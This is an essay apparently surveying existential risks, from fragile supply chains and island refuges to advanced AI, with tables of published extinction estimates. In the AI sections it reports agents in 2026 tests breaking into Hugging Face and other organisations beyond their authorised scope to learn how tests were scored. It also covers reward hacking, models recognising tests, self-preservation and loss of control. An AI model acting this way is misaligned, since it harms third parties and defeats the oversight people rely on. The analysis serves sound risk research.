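1. In at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, new technology keeps increasing efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth does not make resources so plentiful that resilience becomes cheap.
3. Some weaknesses remain hard to find before they cause a failure.

The first claim is plausible. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellites, computer chips and distant servers, and a fault in these systems can affect thousands of farms at once. Firms have little incentive to prevent this, because a company that goes bankrupt loses only what it owns, however much damage its failure does to others. But Manheim acknowledges that engineers built computer networks to survive the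 loss of individual machines, so the trend towards fragility is not universal.

The second assumption could fail if people become much richer and spend some of the money on reserves. The third has the best support, as the pigment factory shows. Engineers prepare for the failures they expect, and automation leaves fewer people who can run things by hand when something else goes wrong.

Manheim's argument that fragility leads to collapse requires three further conditions. People must be unable to return to simpler technology, failures must be rare enough for complexity to build up between them, and failures must either spread from system to system or share a common cause. He concludes from the second condition that moderate spending on safety may make things worse. It prevents the small failures that would have warned people, so the eventual failure hits a more complex system.

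All six conditions could be true, but they give little indication of when collapse would happen. Like any lasting state risk, persistent fragility would make collapse almost certain eventually, but that could take decades or tens of thousands of years. Manheim gives no rate, so nobody can compare his hypothesis with Ord's estimates for this century.

### Polycrisis

According to Bartha's summary, Michael Lawrence and colleagues (2024) define a polycrisis as crises in several systems becoming so entangled that they do more harm together than they would separately.

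Many crises begin when a sudden trigger meets a stress that has built up slowly. The failure of Lehman Brothers was a trigger, and years of risky mortgage lending were the stress. Such stresses are easier to identify after the crisis.

The crisis then spreads to other systems. The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted supply chains, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised energy and food prices far from the fighting. Economists have documented these effects in detail, so this step of the argument is well supported.

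The third step, that the combined harm exceeds the sum of the parts, is harder to show because it requires knowing what each crisis would have done alone. Crises can also partly offset each other. Measures against COVID-19 nearly eliminated seasonal influenza for a year, and one influenza lineage, B/Yamagata, seems to have died out.

Lawrence and colleagues think that growing connections are causing crises to coincide more often. They concede that researchers still know little about the links between crises, and a run of bad years could be bad luck rather than a trend. Their definition of a polycrisis sets no minimum death toll, so someone can accept that the world is in one without expecting a global catastrophe.

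### Islands as a test

If trade and travel raise the risk of extinction, isolated places should do better in a disaster, as American Samoa did in the 1918 influenza pandemic. Its governor enforced a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of influenza. In neighbouring Western Samoa, the New Zealand authorities let in a ship with sick passengers, and about a fifth of the population died.

New Zealand did much better in 2020, when it closed its border to most travellers and eliminated COVID-19 within months. It reopened in 2022, after most of its people had been vaccinated. But its cargo ports stayed open throughout, and it imported its vaccines. Pfizer, which supplied most of them, said its vaccine required 280 materials from suppliers in 19 countries. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence online in January 2020, which let researchers elsewhere start designing vaccines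 within days.

Permanent isolation can make a population more vulnerable to disease. Measles killed perhaps a quarter of Fiji's people in 1875 because hardly anybody had been exposed to the virus. Robin Thompson and colleagues argued in a 2019 modelling study that frequent travel can reduce the chance of a severe pandemic by spreading milder, related germs that leave people partly immune to the severe one. This immunity would not help against a germ unlike any that people had encountered before.

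Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2019) compared 20 island states as refuges from an extreme pandemic, using data on location, population, resources and society. Australia ranked first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. All three are rich and trade heavily. New Zealand grows far more food than it eats, but it closed its only oil refinery in 2022, so its farmers now depend on imported diesel.

Large countries may cope better without trade. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the United States could start making enough food without outdoor crops before its stocks ran out. It assumes no foreign trade, although it describes a complete stop as unlikely. It notes that the country's large food reserves and varied industry would help, and few other countries have both.

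To prevent extinction by disease, only a few places have to keep the germ out. New Zealand alone has 5 million people, about 60 times the 80,000 survivors that Rodriguez gives as the upper threshold for likely extinction. Permanently isolating everyone else would therefore add little protection against extinction, and it would make ordinary famines worse. Preparing a few islands to close their borders quickly, and storing the fuel and medicine they would need, is more useful. They would still have to notice the germ in time, which would be difficult if it had a long incubation period.

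### Cause or carrier

Most of the disasters described here began with something other than trade or travel, such as a virus, a war or a drought. The trade and travel network could be the main cause of an existential catastrophe only if a minor failure spread through it until supplies stopped nearly everywhere, and people never recovered.

The closest historical case may be the end of the Bronze Age, around 1200 BC, when trade across the eastern Mediterranean broke down and several states fell within a few decades. Historians debate how much the loss of trade contributed to their fall. The Greeks stopped writing for about four centuries, but people survived and eventually built larger societies, partly because neighboring peoples had kept skills such as writing.

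A worldwide breakdown today would leave no outside society to help, and it could kill an enormous number of people in cities. It would do much less direct harm to subsistence farmers, who number one to two billion by Rodriguez's estimate. They and their descendants would still have farmland, a habitable climate, and plenty of metal and written knowledge to rebuild with. So a breakdown of trade and travel alone could be a global catastrophe, but it is very unlikely to be an existential one.

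Trade and travel matter more for spreading disasters than for causing them. Air travel could take an engineered pathogen to nearly every city before anyone had identified it, and a food trade that depends on a few exporters could turn a regional war into hunger on several continents. Nobody has measured whether these dangers outweigh the famines and epidemics that trade and travel help to prevent. Governments could reduce the dangers while keeping most of the benefits, for instance by storing more grain, finding second suppliers for essential goods and practising how to close borders to people while keeping ports open to freight.

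## What kind of existential risk advanced AI would be

Advanced AI could start a disaster in several quite different ways, whereas trade and travel mostly spread disasters that begin with something else. A terrorist might use AI to design a virus, a system might escape its developers' control, or people might hand over so much work and authority to machines that they could never take it back. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is are often thinking of different scenarios.

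### Four routes to catastrophe

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, classify AI risks by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do harm. In misalignment, an AI system pursues aims that people did not intend. Systemic risks come from how AI becomes part of economies and governments, without anyone planning the result. They list competition between developers separately, because it makes all the other risks worse.

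Misuse is the easiest route to imagine. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and investigators concluded that the sender had expert knowledge and advanced laboratory equipment. Chin uses the case to illustrate the worry that AI could supply some of that expertise to people who lack it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Nobody knows how much the difficulty of getting and handling the materials still limits novices. To cause extinction, a weapon would also have to reach nearly everyone, so a contagious virus is a greater worry than anthrax, which rarely spreads between people. A dictator who used AI to watch and control everybody could also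 cause an existential catastrophe without killing many people, if the regime were permanent.

Military escalation is a less direct risk from AI. The AI arms race that worries Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen could raise tension until almost any incident started a war. Chin compares this with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly but made wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan much worse. AI would be a risk factor in such a war, but nuclear or biological weapons would probably cause most of the deaths.

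Most people who talk about existential risk from AI mean loss of control, but "loss of control" covers events of very different severity. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use the term whenever developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. They distinguish three degrees: a deviation that does little harm and is easy to stop, a "bounded" loss of control that does severe harm but that people can end, and a "strict" one that does severe harm and is very hard to end. Only the strict kind could be existential, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not lead to extinction.

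The remaining route, gradual disempowerment, needs no rebellion by machines. People would lose their influence because nobody needed them any more.

### The loss-of-control argument

The usual argument has five premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. People will build AI systems that can plan and act at least as well as they can.
2. Some of these systems will pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
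3. Those systems will gain a great deal of power.
4. People will fail to correct them in time.
5. The result will be permanent.

The main doubt about the first premise is that AI may stay too unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current abilities as "jagged" because the same system can answer graduate-level science questions and fail at something basic. But developers don't have to fix every weakness, since a system that could run a company would be capable enough for the rest of the argument even if it still made silly mistakes about pictures.

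The second premise relies on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, people tell a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a system with enough general intelligence to outwit humanity should also be able to reflect on its goals, and might see that making paperclips is pointless. Defenders of the thesis reply that a system could understand why people find a goal pointless and still pursue it.

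The paperclip story also looks dated because today's language models usually interpret instructions the way people mean them. Getting a system to act on that interpretation is harder. Training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a system may learn to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

The third premise depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and hard to achieve after someone has switched the system off. The claim is much more convincing for a system with an open-ended, long-term goal than for one that books a flight and stops. Chin adds that arguments for a sudden takeover usually leave out the physical steps. In his own diagram, he takes these steps from a work of fiction in which an AI makes bioweapons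 and builds drones.

Chess players start with equal pieces, but an AI would start without an army or a factory. This limits the common argument that an AI could be expected to defeat humans, as a chess champion can be expected to beat a beginner, even if nobody can foresee the moves. People might, however, give AI systems comparable resources. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a New York Times article of September 2026, Broad and Metz report the concern that companies will connect AI systems to power grids, stock markets and weapons. Chin draws a comparison with the Chilean coup of 1973, when the armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. The soldiers already had the weapons, so the comparison suggests that the danger depends heavily on what people let AI systems control.

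One objection to the fourth premise is that developers can monitor a system, restrict what it can reach and turn it off. Uuk and colleagues note that people might keep control even of a misaligned system if the safeguards were good enough. Small failures should also give some warning. However, AI models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a dangerous ability may not show up until after release. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Turning off a system that banks and hospitals relied on would also be expensive, which would tempt people to wait.

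History counts most strongly against the fifth premise, since people have outlived every tyranny so far. Defenders answer that regimes fall because rulers die, soldiers change sides and workers refuse to work, and that none of this would weaken machines that could copy themselves and run their own industry. That answer is convincing for systems that had already taken over the whole economy, but not for a system that had stolen some computing power and still needed people to keep the power stations running.

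Two people can agree that every premise is quite possible and still differ tenfold about the conclusion, because small disagreements about the premises compound. Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, gets 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%, while someone who gives each 50% gets about 3%. These figures are only illustrative, and splitting the argument into ten premises instead of five would make it easy to get a lower one.

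### Decisive and accumulative risk

All of this describes a decisive risk, which Kasirzadeh (2024) defines in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* as an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or permanently reduces its potential. Her other type is an accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

Her example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Automation has removed almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot organise a response, so regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The collapse involves no superintelligence, and no single AI system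 could have caused it.

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale. As Chin recounts, one large sale set off a chain of selling by automated trading programs that wiped nearly a trillion dollars off American shares. Such programs had taken years to become common, but the market fell within minutes. Prices recovered within half an hour, however, and Kasirzadeh's scenario has to rule out such a recovery.

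She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. Liu and colleagues gave much the same answer about fragile societies, but neither answer explains why the survivors would never rebuild.

The accumulative account is more useful for deciding which systems to watch. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) criticise the European Union's AI Act for linking systemic risk to the most advanced models, identified mainly by how much computing was used to train them. A weaker model could do more damage if hundreds of employers, lenders and websites relied on it and it failed for all of them at once.

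### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow route to existential catastrophe that might not include a collapse. They think economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot work without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, so businesses have had customers with money to spend.

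If AI does most work more cheaply than people, the money now paid in wages stops going to workers. A firm that insists on human staff and human decisions loses business to firms that use AI. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, while people and machines still complement each other, and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages in the early years would therefore give little assurance that workers will keep their incomes.

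Advanced AI would also change how governments treat their citizens. A state that taxes workers has a reason to keep them educated and reasonably content, while one funded by oil can more easily ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to behave more like the oil state. An AI-funded state would also need fewer human soldiers and police, who have sometimes refused to fire on crowds.

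Harmful ideologies have had a similar limit, because one that kills its followers eventually has no people left to spread it. AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues object to the remedy of having the state tax the machines and share out the money, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They also doubt that making each AI system do exactly what its user wants would help much, since a company's system could follow orders to replace the staff.

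Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably, perhaps better than now, but have little influence over the world's future. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food because machines use these more profitably, and in the worst case they die out. Kulveit and colleagues count both outcomes as losses of human potential. Many people would hesitate to put a comfortable but powerless life in the same category as extinction, and a ranking by extinction risk alone would leave out relative disempowerment.

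Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow accounts include feedback that worsens the harm but none that slows it. People in these accounts hardly organise, strike or fight back, which would be strange if they were losing their jobs and influence. He expects serious conflict to begin before the most advanced systems arrive, because people will see them coming. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they think firms and countries that held out would lose to competitors, and that AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. Jedlička has the better case for the early years, when people could still vote and withhold their work. His objection gets weaker the longer people wait to resist, and conflict could also speed things up if governments turned to AI to win it.

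### Closer to climate change than to a coup

Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to the build-up of greenhouse gases, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total. The comparison works well even in detail.

| | Sudden AI takeover | Accumulative AI risk | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | One or a few very capable systems | Many ordinary systems | Billions of small emissions |
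| Does anyone have to aim at it? | Yes, the AI system | No | No |
| Early signs | Perhaps none | Mounting damage that is hard to attribute | Warming that instruments can measure |
| Why people carry on | They miss the danger or fear falling behind | Each user benefits and others share the harm | Each emitter benefits and others share the harm |
| Who has to act | A few developers and governments | Regulators in many industries and countries | Nearly every country |

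In Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms, a sudden takeover could start as an accident caused by a few people, while accumulative AI risk is mostly a commons risk, like that from burning fossil fuels. Kasirzadeh suggests central controls like those on nuclear weapons for the sudden kind. For the accumulative kind, she suggests a network of bodies that watch particular industries and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

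Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in parts per million, but nobody has a comparable measure of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as the share of national income that goes to AI and the share of large corporate decisions that machines make, but these would be much easier to dispute than a temperature reading.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

AI systems have become much better at working alone. METR, an organisation that tests them, measures the length of tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, although later estimates by others are closer to four months. The trend supports the first premise of the loss-of-control argument but does not indicate what aims such systems would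 have.

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 for evidence about the systems' aims and dangerous abilities. They rated the evidence "weakly plausible" for six of the eight properties they examined, including strategic deception, reward hacking and self-preservation. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability. The evidence was mixed on whether systems can copy themselves without help, and it leaned against situational awareness, roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running.

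None of the 19 studies could show convincingly that its results would carry over from the laboratory to real use. This may be hard to fix, because a fully realistic test of whether an AI system can escape would involve giving it a real opportunity to do so. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that they included too many striking results, since studies that find nothing attract less attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the recent experiments as evidence about separate abilities, but not as evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

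The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that current systems lack the capabilities that loss of control would require, but are improving in relevant areas. It also finds that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which seems to conflict with Uuk and colleagues' doubts about situational awareness. Both may be right, because a model can recognise an artificial-looking test without knowing much about itself. The report's conclusion is based on evidence up to December 2025, before some of the most worrying incidents.

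In July 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents for hacking ability when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI concluded about a week later that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. Anthropic, another leading developer, disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests.

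These agents acted far outside their authorised scope and broke into real systems to pursue a trivial goal, much as instrumental convergence would predict. That supports the second premise and, more weakly, the third. The week's delay is a reason to doubt that developers will notice trouble quickly. But the incidents are not evidence that the agents were trying to gain lasting power, and people did regain control. On Uuk and colleagues' scale, the incidents were somewhere between a deviation and a bounded loss of control.

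Developers' own safety reports mostly concern misuse. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 (2026) said that, without safeguards, the model could greatly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Companies have reasons to exaggerate their products' power and play down the dangers, so outside checks matter. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved a later model before release, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

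There is less evidence for gradual disempowerment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no effect on overall employment, but it did find signs of lower demand for young workers in some jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. Such a decline would be at most the first step of the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, and earlier technologies also displaced some workers without making people in general unnecessary.

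### What the sceptics say now

The incidents have not persuaded everyone. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers. He would worry more about a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions than about an AI doing so. That ranking is sensible for accidents today, but it is less informative about later systems or about an AI that helps somebody make the virus.

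Two other critics in the article question where the fear comes from. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, was at Oxford when many of these ideas were taking shape, and he thinks too many people fit every new event into a story they have told for more than a decade. Branton DeMoss, an AI researcher at Oxford, says the usual framing of the problem dates from before deep learning, the method behind today's systems, and has hardly changed since. An old idea can still be right, but if many of the people who are worried learned the argument from the same few books, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. DeMoss's point applies much better to the paperclip story than to gradual disempowerment, which doesn't depend on any particular kind of machine.

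James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones, which is why many are more nervous in aeroplanes than in cars. AI is new, hard to understand and outside most people's control, so it would cause alarm even if it were not very dangerous. The same tendency could make people too relaxed about AI after ten years of daily use.

### What sets AI apart from the other worries

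AI systems may respond strategically to countermeasures, unlike carbon dioxide or birth rates. This affects research as well as defence, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. The difficulty mainly concerns loss of control. In gradual disempowerment, the resistance would come from companies and governments that profit from AI, which is a familiar problem from tobacco and oil.

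There is no historical record of advanced AI. No threat has caused human extinction, but climate researchers can study past warm periods, and epidemiologists can study past plagues. For AI, people have to rely on analogies to coups, market crashes and oil states, each of which resembles only part of the problem. Estimates therefore depend heavily on theory, and a single year of surprising evidence can reasonably change them a lot.

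Finally, AI could raise or lower the other risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Attackers could use that ability to break into a power grid, unless defenders use it to fix the grid's software first. Nobody knows which side will gain more. Data centres add to carbon emissions, though AI might help engineers design cleaner sources of power. Biological knowledge from AI can likewise be used to develop either weapons or vaccines.

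AI's place in a ranking could depend a good deal on how much it reduces other risks. Suppose AI halved the risk from engineered pandemics, which Ord puts at 1 in 30 over a century. That would remove about 1.7 percentage points of existential risk, a sixth of the 10 points he attributes to AI itself. Someone who put AI's own risk at only 1% would conclude from the same assumption that building AI makes humanity safer.

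## Rankings by estimated probability of extinction

Many people have estimated the probability that humanity will end, including Ord, who put it at 10% from AI and 0.1% from climate change. Published estimates for AI range from under 0.5% to 70%, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they answered very different questions.

### The 2008 conference survey

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed people at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. They asked how likely each of eight causes was to kill a million people, a billion people or everybody before 2100. Their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) gives the median answers:

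| Cause | A million dead | A billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

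AI ranks seventh of the eight causes in the first column and joint first in the last, while natural pandemics fall from second to seventh. The same people answered both questions, so the rankings differ only because the questions do. Read literally, the medians mean that an AI disaster that killed a million people would have an even chance of killing everybody, while a natural pandemic that deadly would have about a 1 in 1,200 chance.

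The median for extinction from any cause was 19%. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that this is close to Ord's total of one in six, and that emerging technology accounts for most of the risk in both. But Ord later worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, so the two figures are hardly independent. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk are also probably more worried than most. The list did not include climate change, population or trade.

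### Pamlin and Armstrong's twelve risks, and Ord's table

In *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015), a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong collected estimates of the chance of an "infinite impact", meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. This is close to what Ord estimated five years later in *The Precipice*, so the two sets of figures can be compared. Both cover about a century, except that Pamlin and Armstrong's climate figure covers 200 years.

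| Threat | Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) | Ord (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0–10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01% | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen consequences of technology | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.01% | Part of "other" risks, 2% |
| Climate change | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | No figure | 0.1% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.00003% | 0.01% |
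| Asteroids | 0.00013% | 0.0001% |
| Collapse of the global economy or society | No figure | Not listed |
| Bad global governance | No figure | Not listed |

The two estimates are nearly equal for asteroids, which astronomers can count. For engineered pandemics, which have no track record, Ord's figure is more than 300 times Pamlin and Armstrong's. Pamlin and Armstrong's range for AI starts at zero, so by their estimate AI could be the greatest of the twelve risks or no risk at all.

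Ord says his figures are right only to an order of magnitude, and each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even with errors that large, AI (3 to 30%) would rank well above climate change (0.03 to 0.3%), but engineered pandemics could rank above AI. He has explained the AI figure as roughly a 50% chance that people build AI more capable than themselves this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that this ends in existential catastrophe.

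In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed the main risks. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen. For pandemics and AI, he described changes in both directions. Competition between AI developers had sped up, for example, but governments were also paying much more attention to AI. He did not produce a new table of estimates.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

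From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 experts on particular threats. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues describe it in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then worked in mixed teams. Finally, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its own.

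Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100. The organisers therefore gave prizes for accuracy on short-range questions, for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would forecast. They defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

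| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

In each of the first three rows, the experts are specialists in the threat listed. They ranked AI first as a cause of both catastrophe and extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was more likely to cause extinction.

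The tournament had questions about future temperatures and clean energy, but none about climate change as a cause of catastrophe or extinction. Its results are therefore not evidence that AI outranks climate change, although people sometimes cite them as such. A Lancet Commission has since reused forecasters' figures.

The tournament produced no estimate of extinction risk from climate change, and one can't be worked out from its other figures. The superforecasters' extinction estimates for all the named causes add up to less than 0.5%, and their estimate for the total is 1%. The remaining half a percentage point is larger than their figure for AI, but it can't be assigned to climate change, because medians from different questions don't have to add up and the remainder would also include every other unnamed cause.

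### Why the forecasters disagreed

After months of discussion, the experts' and superforecasters' estimates had barely converged. Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for a longer exercise, which it published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. The organisers looked for events before 2030 that would narrow this gap. Even the best of these, such as an independent test showing that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would have closed only a small part of it.

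The two groups' estimates were much closer for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of roughly 40% and 30%. The sceptics mostly expected powerful AI to arrive later and society to have time to adapt. Much of the apparent 200-fold disagreement about AI is therefore about this century, and the gap would be much smaller in a ranking with a longer horizon and a looser definition of disaster.

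By 2025, enough of the tournament's short-range questions had resolved to compare the forecasts with what happened. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate overall, and that both underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than the sceptics did. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because people who forecast the short-range questions well did not consistently give either high or low estimates of long-range risk.

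### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest results. The median researcher put the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The question had no time limit, and a future in which humans are comfortable but powerless might count. The researchers answered in December 2024, before the AI incidents of July 2026 described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

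The median rose from 5 to 10% in a year, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3%. A small change of opinion could have caused the jump in the median, because many people answer such questions with round numbers like 5 or 10, and the median moves from 5 to 10% once slightly more than half of the answers are at 10% or above. Across the three versions of the question in the newest survey, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, that share was between 38 and 51%, depending on the wording.

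It is also hard to know whom the figures represent. Only about a tenth of the nearly 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited replied. According to Portfolio, the survey probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. Selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard, asked a slightly altered version of the question beforehand, gave a mean answer of 50.5%.

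A researcher can also give disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about other risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio reports that in a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern.

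Language models give estimates similar to the researchers'. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and found a median answer of exactly 10%. Nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, while nine in ten human researchers answered between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the earlier surveys, so it would be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts.

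Newspapers in the autumn of 2026 quoted much higher figures from individual researchers. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI. Irving's figure comes from a set of filmed interviews, and their makers call the sample unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. These statements are evidence that some insiders are very worried, but averaging them would be meaningless.

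Opinion may have changed again since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% had preferred a slower pace and 34% a faster one.

### How a low threshold raises the percentages

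The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues looks far more alarming than any of these surveys. They questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, a procedure known as a Delphi study. The experts gave 18 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, but only five when they assumed reasonable precautions.

However, that study counts 100 billion dollars of losses as a catastrophe. Hurricane Katrina cost about 125 billion dollars, so an AI failure with similar losses would qualify even if nobody died. Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would give at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. GlobeNewswire reports that Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them because the categories overlap.

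In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel of AI experts about much larger disasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts put the chance that AI would cause one by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The two studies cover nearly the same years, but the MIT study's estimate for a typical risk is at least 10 times the panel's figure for all AI risks together.

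Different experts took part, so the threshold might not explain all of that. But the panel also considered a low threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave that a 62% chance by 2050. For the death of a tenth of humanity by the same year, the figures were 1% with slow progress and 5% with rapid progress. The experts and the year are the same for both thresholds, so the threshold alone changes the answer by a factor of 12 or more.

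### The main estimates together

Medians appear in this table wherever more than two people answered. A dash means that no comparable climate estimate exists.

| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Outcome | Horizon | AI | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction | By 2100 | 5% | – |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Two authors, using published estimates | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 100 years (climate: 200) | 0–10% | 0.01% |
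| Ord, 2020 | One author | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | 10% | 0.1% |
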